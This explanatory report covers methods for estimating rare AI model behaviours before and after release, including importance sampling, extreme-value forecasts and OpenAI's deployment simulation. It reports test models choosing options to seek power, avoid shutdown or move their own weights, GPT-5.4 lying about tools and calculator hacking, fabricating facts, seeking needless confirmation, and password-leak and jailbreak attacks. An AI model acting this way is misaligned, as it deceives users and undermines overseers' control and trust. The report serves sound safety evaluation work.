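Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by changing the original models' internal activations. Larger changes produced more harmful answers, but also moved the proposal further from the original and made the estimates less stable. The researchers reduced this problem by blending the two models' predictions, and by letting the altered model write only the beginning of an answer before the original finished it. The later tokens then have the same probabilities under the proposal and the original, so they don't affect the weight.

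With these adjustments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy. It could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from about 500 samples. The reduction was far from the ideal 10,000-fold, partly because the weights were uneven and partly because many of the rates in the test were higher than one in 10,000, and direct sampling needs fewer samples to estimate higher rates.

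The method also worked when users weren't asking for anything harmful. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to measure how often two models flattered the user, and another 20 to measure how often they made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per question and left out questions where those samples contained no harmful answers, so the lowest rate they could check this way was one in 10,000. They also directly sampled answers to some of the paraphrases with the highest estimated rates and confirmed that harmful answers appeared about as often as predicted.

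### Extending a trend from an altered model

Another method, logit path extrapolation, also uses an altered version of the model but doesn't reweight its outputs. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. Testers create a series of mixed models by averaging the logits of the altered and original models, giving the original more weight each time. They measure how often these mixed models comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to estimate the original model's rate.

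When the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increases. Suppose the rate is 20% at a share of 0.5 and 2% at 0.6. If each further increase of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, the original model, where the share is 1, will comply about twice in a million attempts.

Small errors in the measured rates can greatly change this prediction. If the 2% came from two successes in 100 attempts and the true rate was 4%, the line would predict about 64 in a million, 32 times as high. Measuring more points along the line reduces this error.

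One test of the method used Qwen 3 4B and requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The goal was to separate the requests it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. The method did this as well as direct sampling, with up to 30 times fewer attempts. It also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the altered model as the proposal, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues used.

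This test measures whether the method ranks requests correctly, not whether its estimated rates are accurate. If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking would be the same.

The extrapolation can also be wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. In the example with private data, the mixed models would mostly quote the data, so the trend would describe quotations and miss links. Importance sampling would eventually correct this error, because enough samples would include links, but extrapolating from more samples of the same mixed models would only measure the wrong trend more precisely.

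### Training a proposal model for rarer events

Angell and colleagues used examples of the behaviour to build and adjust their proposal models. If a behaviour occurs once in a billion outputs, a tester may have none. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, instead trains a copy of the original model using a signal that increases as the copy's outputs get closer to the event.

Suppose the event is an agent obtaining extra permissions and then deleting a database. The signal could reward any delete command, even one that fails because the agent lacks permission. This helps the proposal model move towards the event before any sample contains all of it, while the final estimate counts only complete events. If the signal is too broad, the tester wastes some samples. If the signal leaves out some of the ways the event can happen, the estimate will usually be too low.

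The training also penalises the proposal model for moving too far from the original, and increases the penalty when the weights in recent samples look uneven. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this check can fail, since the weights may look even only because the outputs with the largest weights haven't appeared yet.

Testing the method on very rare events requires another way to find their true probabilities. Most of the events tested were a model writing a particular token within its next 10 to 50 tokens. At every step, a model assigns a probability to each possible token, so even an output that doesn't contain the chosen token helps show how likely it was. These probabilities gave reliable reference values for events as rare as one in a billion.

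One test used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million. With 50-token outputs, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples on average to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Even including training, which used another 38,400 outputs for each event, Iterative Unalignment needed about 950 times less computation. For events in this range, the average reduction in computation was more than 800-fold at every output length and accuracy level reported.

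The savings were much smaller when the event required three words. The table gives results for the most common and the rarest events of each kind, with ten-token outputs.

| Words that must appear | Probability | Direct samples | Samples after training | Direct computation divided by the method's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
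| "the", "was", "and", in any order | 6.6 in 1,000 | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 in a million | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

For the two common events, training the proposal model took far more computation than it saved. The method also did worse when the words could appear in any order, because the proposal model had to cover six possible orders instead of one.

A model can deceive a user in far more than six ways, so the results for three words are probably a better guide to dangerous behaviour than the 800-fold saving. Even those results come from very short outputs that a program can check perfectly. Larger models may also need more samples. On single-token events with ten-token outputs, the method needed about 350 samples for GPT-2 Small and about 1,450 for Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters.

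### Whether the proposal's failures resemble real ones

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested how closely the bad outputs of different proposal models match those of the original model. They drew 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in all. They used simple text searches to find seven behaviours, including swearing, mentioning goblins and using Chinese characters.

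The researchers used these responses to make 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a behaviour that occurs between about once in 100,000 responses and once in ten. For each task, a method must produce a new model that shows the behaviour at least 10% of the time. The researchers then compare the new model's outputs with real examples from the original model. They check whether the new model covers the forms the behaviour normally takes, and whether it produces forms the original would almost never use.

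None of the methods tested was both accurate and computationally efficient. Methods that changed only the prompt or the internal activations stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real examples of the behaviour caught up with them after about a million runs and kept improving, but most of those runs were needed to find the examples.

A tester with a million runs could often measure the rate directly. Even the rarest behaviour in the benchmark occurs about ten times in a million responses, which gives a standard error of about 31%. A good proposal model would still help to estimate the rates of rarer behaviours or produce many realistic examples.

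In one task, the prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the behaviour being measured was swearing. When the original model swore, it gave an explanation that happened to include a swear word. One altered model produced a string of broken words with a swear word in it. This output counts as swearing, but the original model would almost never write it, so its weight is close to zero. We would learn very little about how often the original model swears by drawing more of these outputs.

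Xun and colleagues found that proposal models with more realistic outputs also gave more accurate rate estimates. They made the outputs more realistic by blending in the original model's predictions for the first part of a response, then letting the original model finish it. This worked for every method they tried it with, which supports the approach Angell and colleagues took.

In a few tests on larger models, with 27 billion and 31 billion parameters, the methods that didn't require training still produced unrealistic outputs. All the methods did worse on two behaviours that only a language-model judge could recognise, one of which was falsely claiming to have a body. The responses for these two behaviours were much longer than those in the main tests, though the behaviours were not especially rare, at about two and nine in 10,000 responses.

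### Estimating how common a bad input is

These methods all search for rare outputs to a fixed prompt, whereas RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues used to measure runaway answers, searches for rare inputs.

It starts with 1,000 random prompts and measures the length of the model's answer to each. It takes the 100 prompts with the longest answers and makes small random changes to them, keeping a changed prompt only if its answer is still long enough for the top 10%. It chooses the changes so that the kept prompts stay in the same proportions as in the original mix. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts that represents the top tenth of the original mix. Repeating the process produces sets that represent the top hundredth, the top thousandth, and so on.

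In a run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the length needed to stay in the set rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. About 33.5% of the answers in the final set reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate was therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 in 10,000.

The run used 3,700 answers. The same number of directly sampled answers would be expected to contain only about one that reached 20,000 tokens.

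RareTrap doesn't require an altered model or access to the target model's internals, so outside testers can use it on commercial models. But it works only for behaviours that come in degrees. An 8,000-token answer is clearly a step towards a 20,000-token one, whereas an honest answer may give no sign of how close the model was to lying.

In four cases where the behaviour was common enough to measure directly, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim this confirms that estimates for much rarer behaviour are accurate.

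These rates, like the earlier rates of runaway answers, apply only to the artificial prompts. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests that they were very different from ordinary requests.

Xun and colleagues suggest applying methods for rare outputs to conversations in which another language model plays the user. A tester could then estimate the behaviour's rate over both the simulated user's prompts and the target model's responses. The estimate would still depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones.

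### Finding a failure without learning its rate

Automated red-teaming also changes prompts until a model fails, but it usually gives no way to recover the original failure rate. Suppose a search program tries 1,000 prompts, using earlier results to improve later prompts, and 200 produce dangerous answers. The 20% success rate depends on how well the program searches, and a better program might succeed 60% of the time against the same model.

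To reweight these results, the tester would need to know how likely the search program was to try each prompt and how often users send it. But a program that chooses prompts based on earlier failures usually doesn't calculate how likely it was to choose each one.

RareTrap also concentrates on prompts that produce bad results, but it tracks what share of the original mix each set represents. Without tracking those shares, a search that kept only the worst prompts at each stage could find the same runaway answers but could not estimate how common they were.

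A successful search can provide a lower limit on the overall failure rate. If one user request in 100,000 is of a kind the search found, and the model fails on half of those requests, the rate is at least one in 200,000. The true rate could be much higher if the search missed other kinds of failure.

Developers also need examples of a problem to fix it, and some methods of estimating its rate produce them as a by-product. Eshra and colleagues suggest retraining the model on the prompts they found, then estimating the rate again. Because the second estimate uses the same mix of prompts, it can show whether the problem has become rarer. By contrast, if a second search finds fewer failures, they might only have become harder for the search program to find.

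### Applying the methods to dangerous behaviour

A tester has to choose a behaviour before making a model that shows it often. A version of the original model that refuses fewer requests may be a good proposal for measuring harmful answers but no more likely than the original to sabotage a user's code. The tester could train another version on examples of sabotage, but it might copy those examples and miss the methods the original would use. PosteriorBench can detect this kind of mismatch only because the researchers could collect real examples from a small model.

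Agents pose a further problem because they may write thousands of tokens over many steps. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their formula to conversations with several turns, but the weight then includes a ratio for every turn. They tested only single responses from models that don't write out their reasoning first. RareTrap has produced estimates for much larger commercial models, but only for the length of their answers.

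Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem of false alarms either. In the earlier example, the original model gives harmless answers 99.99% of the time and the proposal model gives them half the time, so a typical harmless answer has a weight of about 2 and a harmful answer has a weight of 1/5,000. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer, it counts as much as 10,000 harmful ones.

If the judge makes this mistake on one harmless answer in 1,000, about 95% of tests with 100 samples will not include it and will look accurate. The others will overestimate the rate by a factor of about 200. But the tester will have only about 50 flagged answers to read, and can start with those that have the largest weights. This makes checking by hand much easier than in a direct test, where the judge might flag thousands of harmless answers.

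### What this changes for testing propensities

Importance sampling lets someone measuring a propensity change the test conditions, though less freely than a capability tester can. They can use an altered model or an unusual prompt, as long as they can calculate how likely the original set-up was to produce each output.

This condition rules out some useful changes to the test set-up. If a tester gives an agent a new tool, the agent may do things that are impossible in the original set-up. Those actions could prove that the model has a capability, but they have a weight of zero in an estimate of how often the model behaves that way without the tool.

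Testers can use the same mathematics to measure how reliably a model performs a task. Suppose a model rarely writes working exploits. A tester could train a copy to write them more often, then use importance sampling to estimate the original's success rate. Because the importance weights are exact, this estimate would avoid the bias of expert best-of-N.

To estimate a propensity, the tester must also average over the queries users send, and a good proposal model doesn't help with queries missing from the test. If the model behaves badly on only one query in a million, a test of 1,000 random queries has about a 0.1% chance of including such a query, however precisely the tester measures the behaviour on each one. The tester would need to either find the dangerous query or extrapolate from the tested queries to the much larger number that users will send.

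## Forecasts from small tests compared with larger samples and real use

Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability p(x) of each query in a small test, then extrapolate how the highest values rise as the number of queries grows. If the riskiest of 100 queries produces a behaviour one time in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it one time in 100, a tester can estimate the probability for the riskiest of 100,000, even if every test output was harmless. Unlike SABER, which forecasts the effect of more attempts at the same requests, this method forecasts the effect of more queries.

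### Worst query, frequency and aggregate risk

For a deployment in which users send n queries, Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p(x) is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It counts only queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) … (1 − p(xₙ)).

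Worst-query risk is the closest of the three to a measure of capability, while behaviour frequency and aggregate risk are closer to propensities.

### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Elicitation probabilities can differ by many powers of ten, so Jones and colleagues convert each one to an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher probability gives a higher score. One in 10,000 becomes −2.22, one in 100 becomes −1.53, and 50% becomes 0.37.

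Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for the highest scores,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope, a. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest test scores by ordinary least squares. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

They use this as the forecast for the highest score among n queries, and convert it back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

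Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls steadily with more optimisation. They reason that searching through more queries is also a kind of optimisation. A straight line is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed for any particular model and behaviour.

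Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester estimates p(x) for 999 queries. The usual convention places the i-th highest of M scores at S = i/(M + 1), so the highest score stands for one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for one in 100. Suppose the highest probability is 1%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and the other eight fall exactly on the line between them. Then a is about −3.32 and b is about −11.98, which gives these forecasts:

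| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 0.55 | 56% | Forecast |

No test query produced the behaviour more than 1% of the time, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce it about a third of the time. About one query in 540,000 is forecast to produce it more than half the time. The forecast probabilities for 100,000 queries add up to between five and six expected bad outputs, so the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one, is over 99%. A tester who drew one output from each of the ten riskiest test queries would have only about a 2% chance of seeing the behaviour.

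A small error in the slope changes the forecast of the worst query's probability much less than the forecast of how often queries exceed a threshold. In the example, the worst query's probability rises from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ to 10^−0.5 as the number of queries grows from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000, so the exponent halves with each tenfold increase. If the exponent really shrank to 0.6 of its previous value each time, the worst of 100,000 queries would have a probability of 19% instead of 32%. But only about one in 5 million queries would exceed the 50% threshold, so the forecast of their frequency would be nearly ten times too high.

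### Results for misuse and misaligned actions

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They removed queries that already contained the answer. In most of the tests, they saved computation by calculating the probability that a model would write one fixed sentence containing the information, or the keyword in that sentence, instead of sampling replies.

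To study misaligned actions, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) for assistants in fields such as sales, law and medicine. Under each system prompt, the model answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose that option.

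In the main worst-query tests, the researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries or system prompts and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others from the same source. Their method fitted a line to the top ten test scores, while the baseline fitted a normal distribution to all of them. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, with the baseline's in brackets. An error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

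| | Misuse | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Queries seeking dangerous information | System prompts |
| What counts as the behaviour | Writing a fixed sentence or keyword | Choosing the misaligned option out of two |
| Worst-query error | 1.7 (2.4) | 0.06 (0.12) |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 24% |
| Thresholds for behaviour frequency | 10% to 90% | 50% |
| Behaviour-frequency error | 0.76 to 0.84 (3.31 to 4.04) | 1.05 (4.10) |
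| Aggregate-risk error, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 (2.5) | Not tested |

The method beat the baseline on every measure in the table. The largest improvement was in behaviour frequency, where the baseline was typically wrong by a factor of thousands.

The forecasts were more accurate for misaligned actions than for misuse on worst-query risk, but less accurate on behaviour frequency. The worst-query error was 0.06 orders of magnitude (about 15%) for misaligned actions and 1.7 (a factor of about 50) for misuse. For behaviour frequency, the misuse forecasts were off by about six- or sevenfold, compared with elevenfold for misaligned actions.

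The worst-query error depends heavily on the range of possible probabilities. A model may have a tiny chance of writing one exact sentence, so a forecast of that chance can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. When the model chooses between two options, the worst system prompt may already make the misaligned choice very likely. If the true probability is 90%, a forecast of 78% is off by only 0.06 orders of magnitude.

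A smaller experiment allows a closer comparison. The researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that included the keyword anywhere, using only substances for which no query in an initial test had reached 50%. The worst-query error was 0.17, compared with 0.19 for misaligned actions when no system prompt in the test had reached 50%. The experiments still differ, since the one with full replies extended only to 10,000 queries, but much of the gap between 1.7 and 0.06 probably comes from differences in what the researchers measured.

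In the same experiment with Haiku, using the highest probability seen in testing as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the line correctly predicted the rise above 50% three-quarters of the time.

Both columns of the table measure propensities. The misuse tests measure how readily a model gives information that the researchers had already chosen, not whether it can do something nobody has seen it do. A capability tester could still use the worst-query forecast. The tester could use the success rates of 1,000 prompts on a hard task to estimate how well the best of 100,000 prompts from the same source would work, and then decide whether a larger search is worth the money.

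Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose whether an expensive or a cheap model should write red-teaming attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference to the best prompt's probability, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

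### Rare kinds of query that the test misses

An independent test of the method on real prompts was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each message by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, with sizes from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

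They detail one of the larger errors, in which the method used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others and was too low by a factor of about 60. The researchers had split the prompts at random, so a change in what users were asking can't explain the error. The second set was also only about eight times as large as the first, so the extrapolation was short.

Jones and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with more forecasts too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis accounts for both results. Part of the error comes from chance. On average, the highest test scores are rarer than their assigned positions imply, so the scores seem to climb too quickly and the forecast tends to be too high. The forecast can also be wrong in either direction if the true distribution of scores bends away from the line. If the test misses a rare and dangerous kind of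 query, the forecast will be too low.

Suppose that, in the invented example, one query in 20,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 999 queries has only about a 5% chance of including such a query, while 100,000 queries from users will include about five. The line fitted to the ordinary queries gives a rate of one in 540,000 for queries above the 50% threshold, but the true rate is at least 27 times as high.

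Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that its risks become easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. They tried this on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely.

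This approach needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version of the password game without the usual protection, training made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare attacks. The researchers tested the models only on the kinds of task used in training.

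Another extension, by Angell and colleagues, improves the scores used in the forecast. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query, rather than using fixed sentences and keywords. With extreme value theory, they could then accurately predict a model's average and worst-case harm on untested queries. This makes it more practical to forecast harmful answers in general, but the tested queries still have to be representative.

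A newly invented prompting technique, scaffold or jailbreak breaks that assumption, so forecasts of both capabilities and propensities miss its effect. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test and deployment queries, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may apply models in new settings. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two distributions of queries are very similar by standard measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough. When they took test prompts in the password game only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

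### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations with an older model and have a new model write the next reply, which makes the test queries more representative of real use. Automated graders identify the replies that show a behaviour, and the researchers use the share of such replies as their forecast for the new model, without fitting a curve. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

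The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour, 11 of which were harmful content or unhealthy interaction, such as hate and emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task when the model hadn't. The data excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments, use through other companies' software, and OpenAI's coding agent, so the rates mainly describe ordinary chatbot use.

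Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were evaluations. It flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. Replay therefore gives a model less opportunity to behave well only because it recognises a test.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The model was already out by then, so the final forecasts could not have informed the decision to release it. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

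### Which forecasts were accurate

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They first tested whether each method could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. Both methods covered nine categories of harmful content, and across the three releases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

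This is a small sample, and only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two. Three of the six Challenging Prompts errors involved extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so the tests could not predict a change in either direction. Over all 27 comparisons, including smaller changes, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

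The simulated rates were often close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7.

However, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked equally well overall, although the team had predicted that the simulation would do better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.66). The simulation was most useful when rates changed substantially, beating the simple assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 and in three of the nine that changed less.

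A few categories illustrate the range of results. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

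The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common. This success and this error nearly cancelled out in the statistical test, which gives more weight to common behaviours. The simulation had the worse average score. It would have had the better one if fabricated facts were excluded, but not if only calculator hacking were.

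### The error on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a large fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

This error is too large to be due to chance. 200,000 simulated replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and about three at the forecast rate.

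To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The users' messages were the ones GPT-5.4 had received in real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to see how much the change in conversations mattered. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

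The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from the system that serves real users, a mismatch they have since corrected. A test for a behaviour that involves a browser can therefore use the right messages and still give the wrong rate. Capability tests have a similar weakness when their tools work differently from the ones people will use.

Agents make this harder because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. A developer can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as random guessing, after the researchers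 gave the simulating model the original record, the relevant code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations, so the team also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. WildChat is still useful for a rough estimate, although its conversations are from 2023 and 2024 and involve much older models.

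Changing conversations had only a small effect, which is evidence that ordinary use did not shift much between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different tools or abilities.

### Behaviour below the detection threshold

A developer can forecast the rate of a behaviour only after someone has thought to look for it, so Williams and colleagues also used an automated audit to search for new kinds of misalignment. They applied it retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, which was new with that model. This shows that the audit can find new misalignment, but calculator hacking was relatively common, and it was the only new kind they knew of in the conversations they studied.

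An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found nothing new, but this result covers only behaviours above the audit's detection threshold of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. A behaviour at that threshold should appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations. Assuming the audit needs at least ten appearances to detect a behaviour, it has a 0.5% chance of missing this one. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

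The audit becomes much less reliable just below this threshold. A behaviour that occurs once in 70,000 conversations has about a 54% chance of appearing at least ten times in the sample, and one that occurs once in 140,000 has about a 3% chance. The audit might detect a behaviour from fewer than ten examples, but the researchers don't count on it. A behaviour slightly below the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion conversations.

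A smaller simulation before release can cover only more common behaviours. With 200,000 replies, the same standard would cover only behaviours that occur at least once in 10,000 replies. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments for measuring known behaviours at about one in 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for anything rarer.

A developer could try to extend these limits by combining the two methods. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use, and replayed conversations would provide such a set. The developer could estimate p(x) for each conversation, perhaps with importance sampling, and fit a line to the highest scores. Extrapolating from a million conversations to ten million would be a much smaller step than some that Jones and colleagues tested. But Schwarzer and Niekum also used messages from real users, and their worst-case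 forecasts were too low for every model.

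## What was discovered only after release, and why testing missed it

A forecast from a small test covers only the kinds of input in that test. After a release, people try other prompts and build other tools, and sometimes they find a capability or behaviour that testing missed. The testers may have drawn too few samples, or they may never have tried the conditions that bring it out. In some cases they had enough samples under the right conditions but didn't check the outputs for it.

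### Step-by-step prompting

The best-known case dates from 2022. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for arithmetic questions. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already made available to customers. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of school word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

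These figures show that the phrase made correct answers much more common, but not that the old prompt would have failed every time in 1,000 attempts. Wang and Zhou's later work suggests that a wide search of ordinary outputs could have found some of the same reasoning.

### One model under two harnesses

A scaffold, or harness, can matter as much as a prompt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives scores for the same model under two harnesses on the same day. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

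In the Standard harness, only the notes the model saves carry over from one request to the next. In the Provider Adapter harness, its hidden reasoning also carries over, and software condenses long conversations. The table gives the score and the total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at four of the six reasoning effort levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
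|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. The better harness also cost less at every level, so a bigger budget would have been a poor substitute for it. ARC Prize did not test whether many repeated attempts in the Standard harness would have closed the gap.

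Both results appeared together, so nobody discovered this ability late. But the comparison shows how far a test can understate a model's ability when the evaluator leaves out features that customers will have. An evaluator may have good reason to leave them out. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models fairly, because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Someone who wants to know what users could achieve needs the other result.

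Mixing scores from different harnesses also causes errors. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, so more than a third of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

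### An outsider's scaffold

Outsiders can also build better scaffolds for models that are already on sale. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one that an independent researcher built largely around GPT-5.2. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, and the solver gets two guesses at applying the same change to a new grid.

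GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 52.9% on its own, at $1.90 per task, while Land's system scored 72.9% on the same hidden tasks, at $38.99 per task. Land's system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle, 21 with GPT-5.2, seven with Gemini 3 and one with Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts receive the puzzle as text, some as a picture, and some have to write a program that produces the answer. The system then calls GPT-5.2 three more times to read all the attempts and choose the final guesses.

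Part of the gain must come from having more attempts. For the price of one run of the system, a tester could run GPT-5.2 alone about 20 times, but Land did not test this. Two other models also contributed, so the extra 20 points can't all be credited to GPT-5.2.

The format clearly mattered too. On the public version of the benchmark, 130 test grids received all 29 attempts, and 15 of those grids were solved in only one format. On one puzzle, seven of ten attempts from a picture succeeded, compared with one of eight from text and none of eleven that involved writing a program. Eleven failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 24%, so more programs might eventually have solved it, but switching to a picture took far fewer attempts.

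Some of the changes that helped would occur to few testers. Models did better with pictures of the puzzle when the pictures were slightly distorted, perhaps because the models then relied on shapes instead of reading cells one by one. When the puzzle was text, a poor layout of the numbers lowered performance by about 10%.

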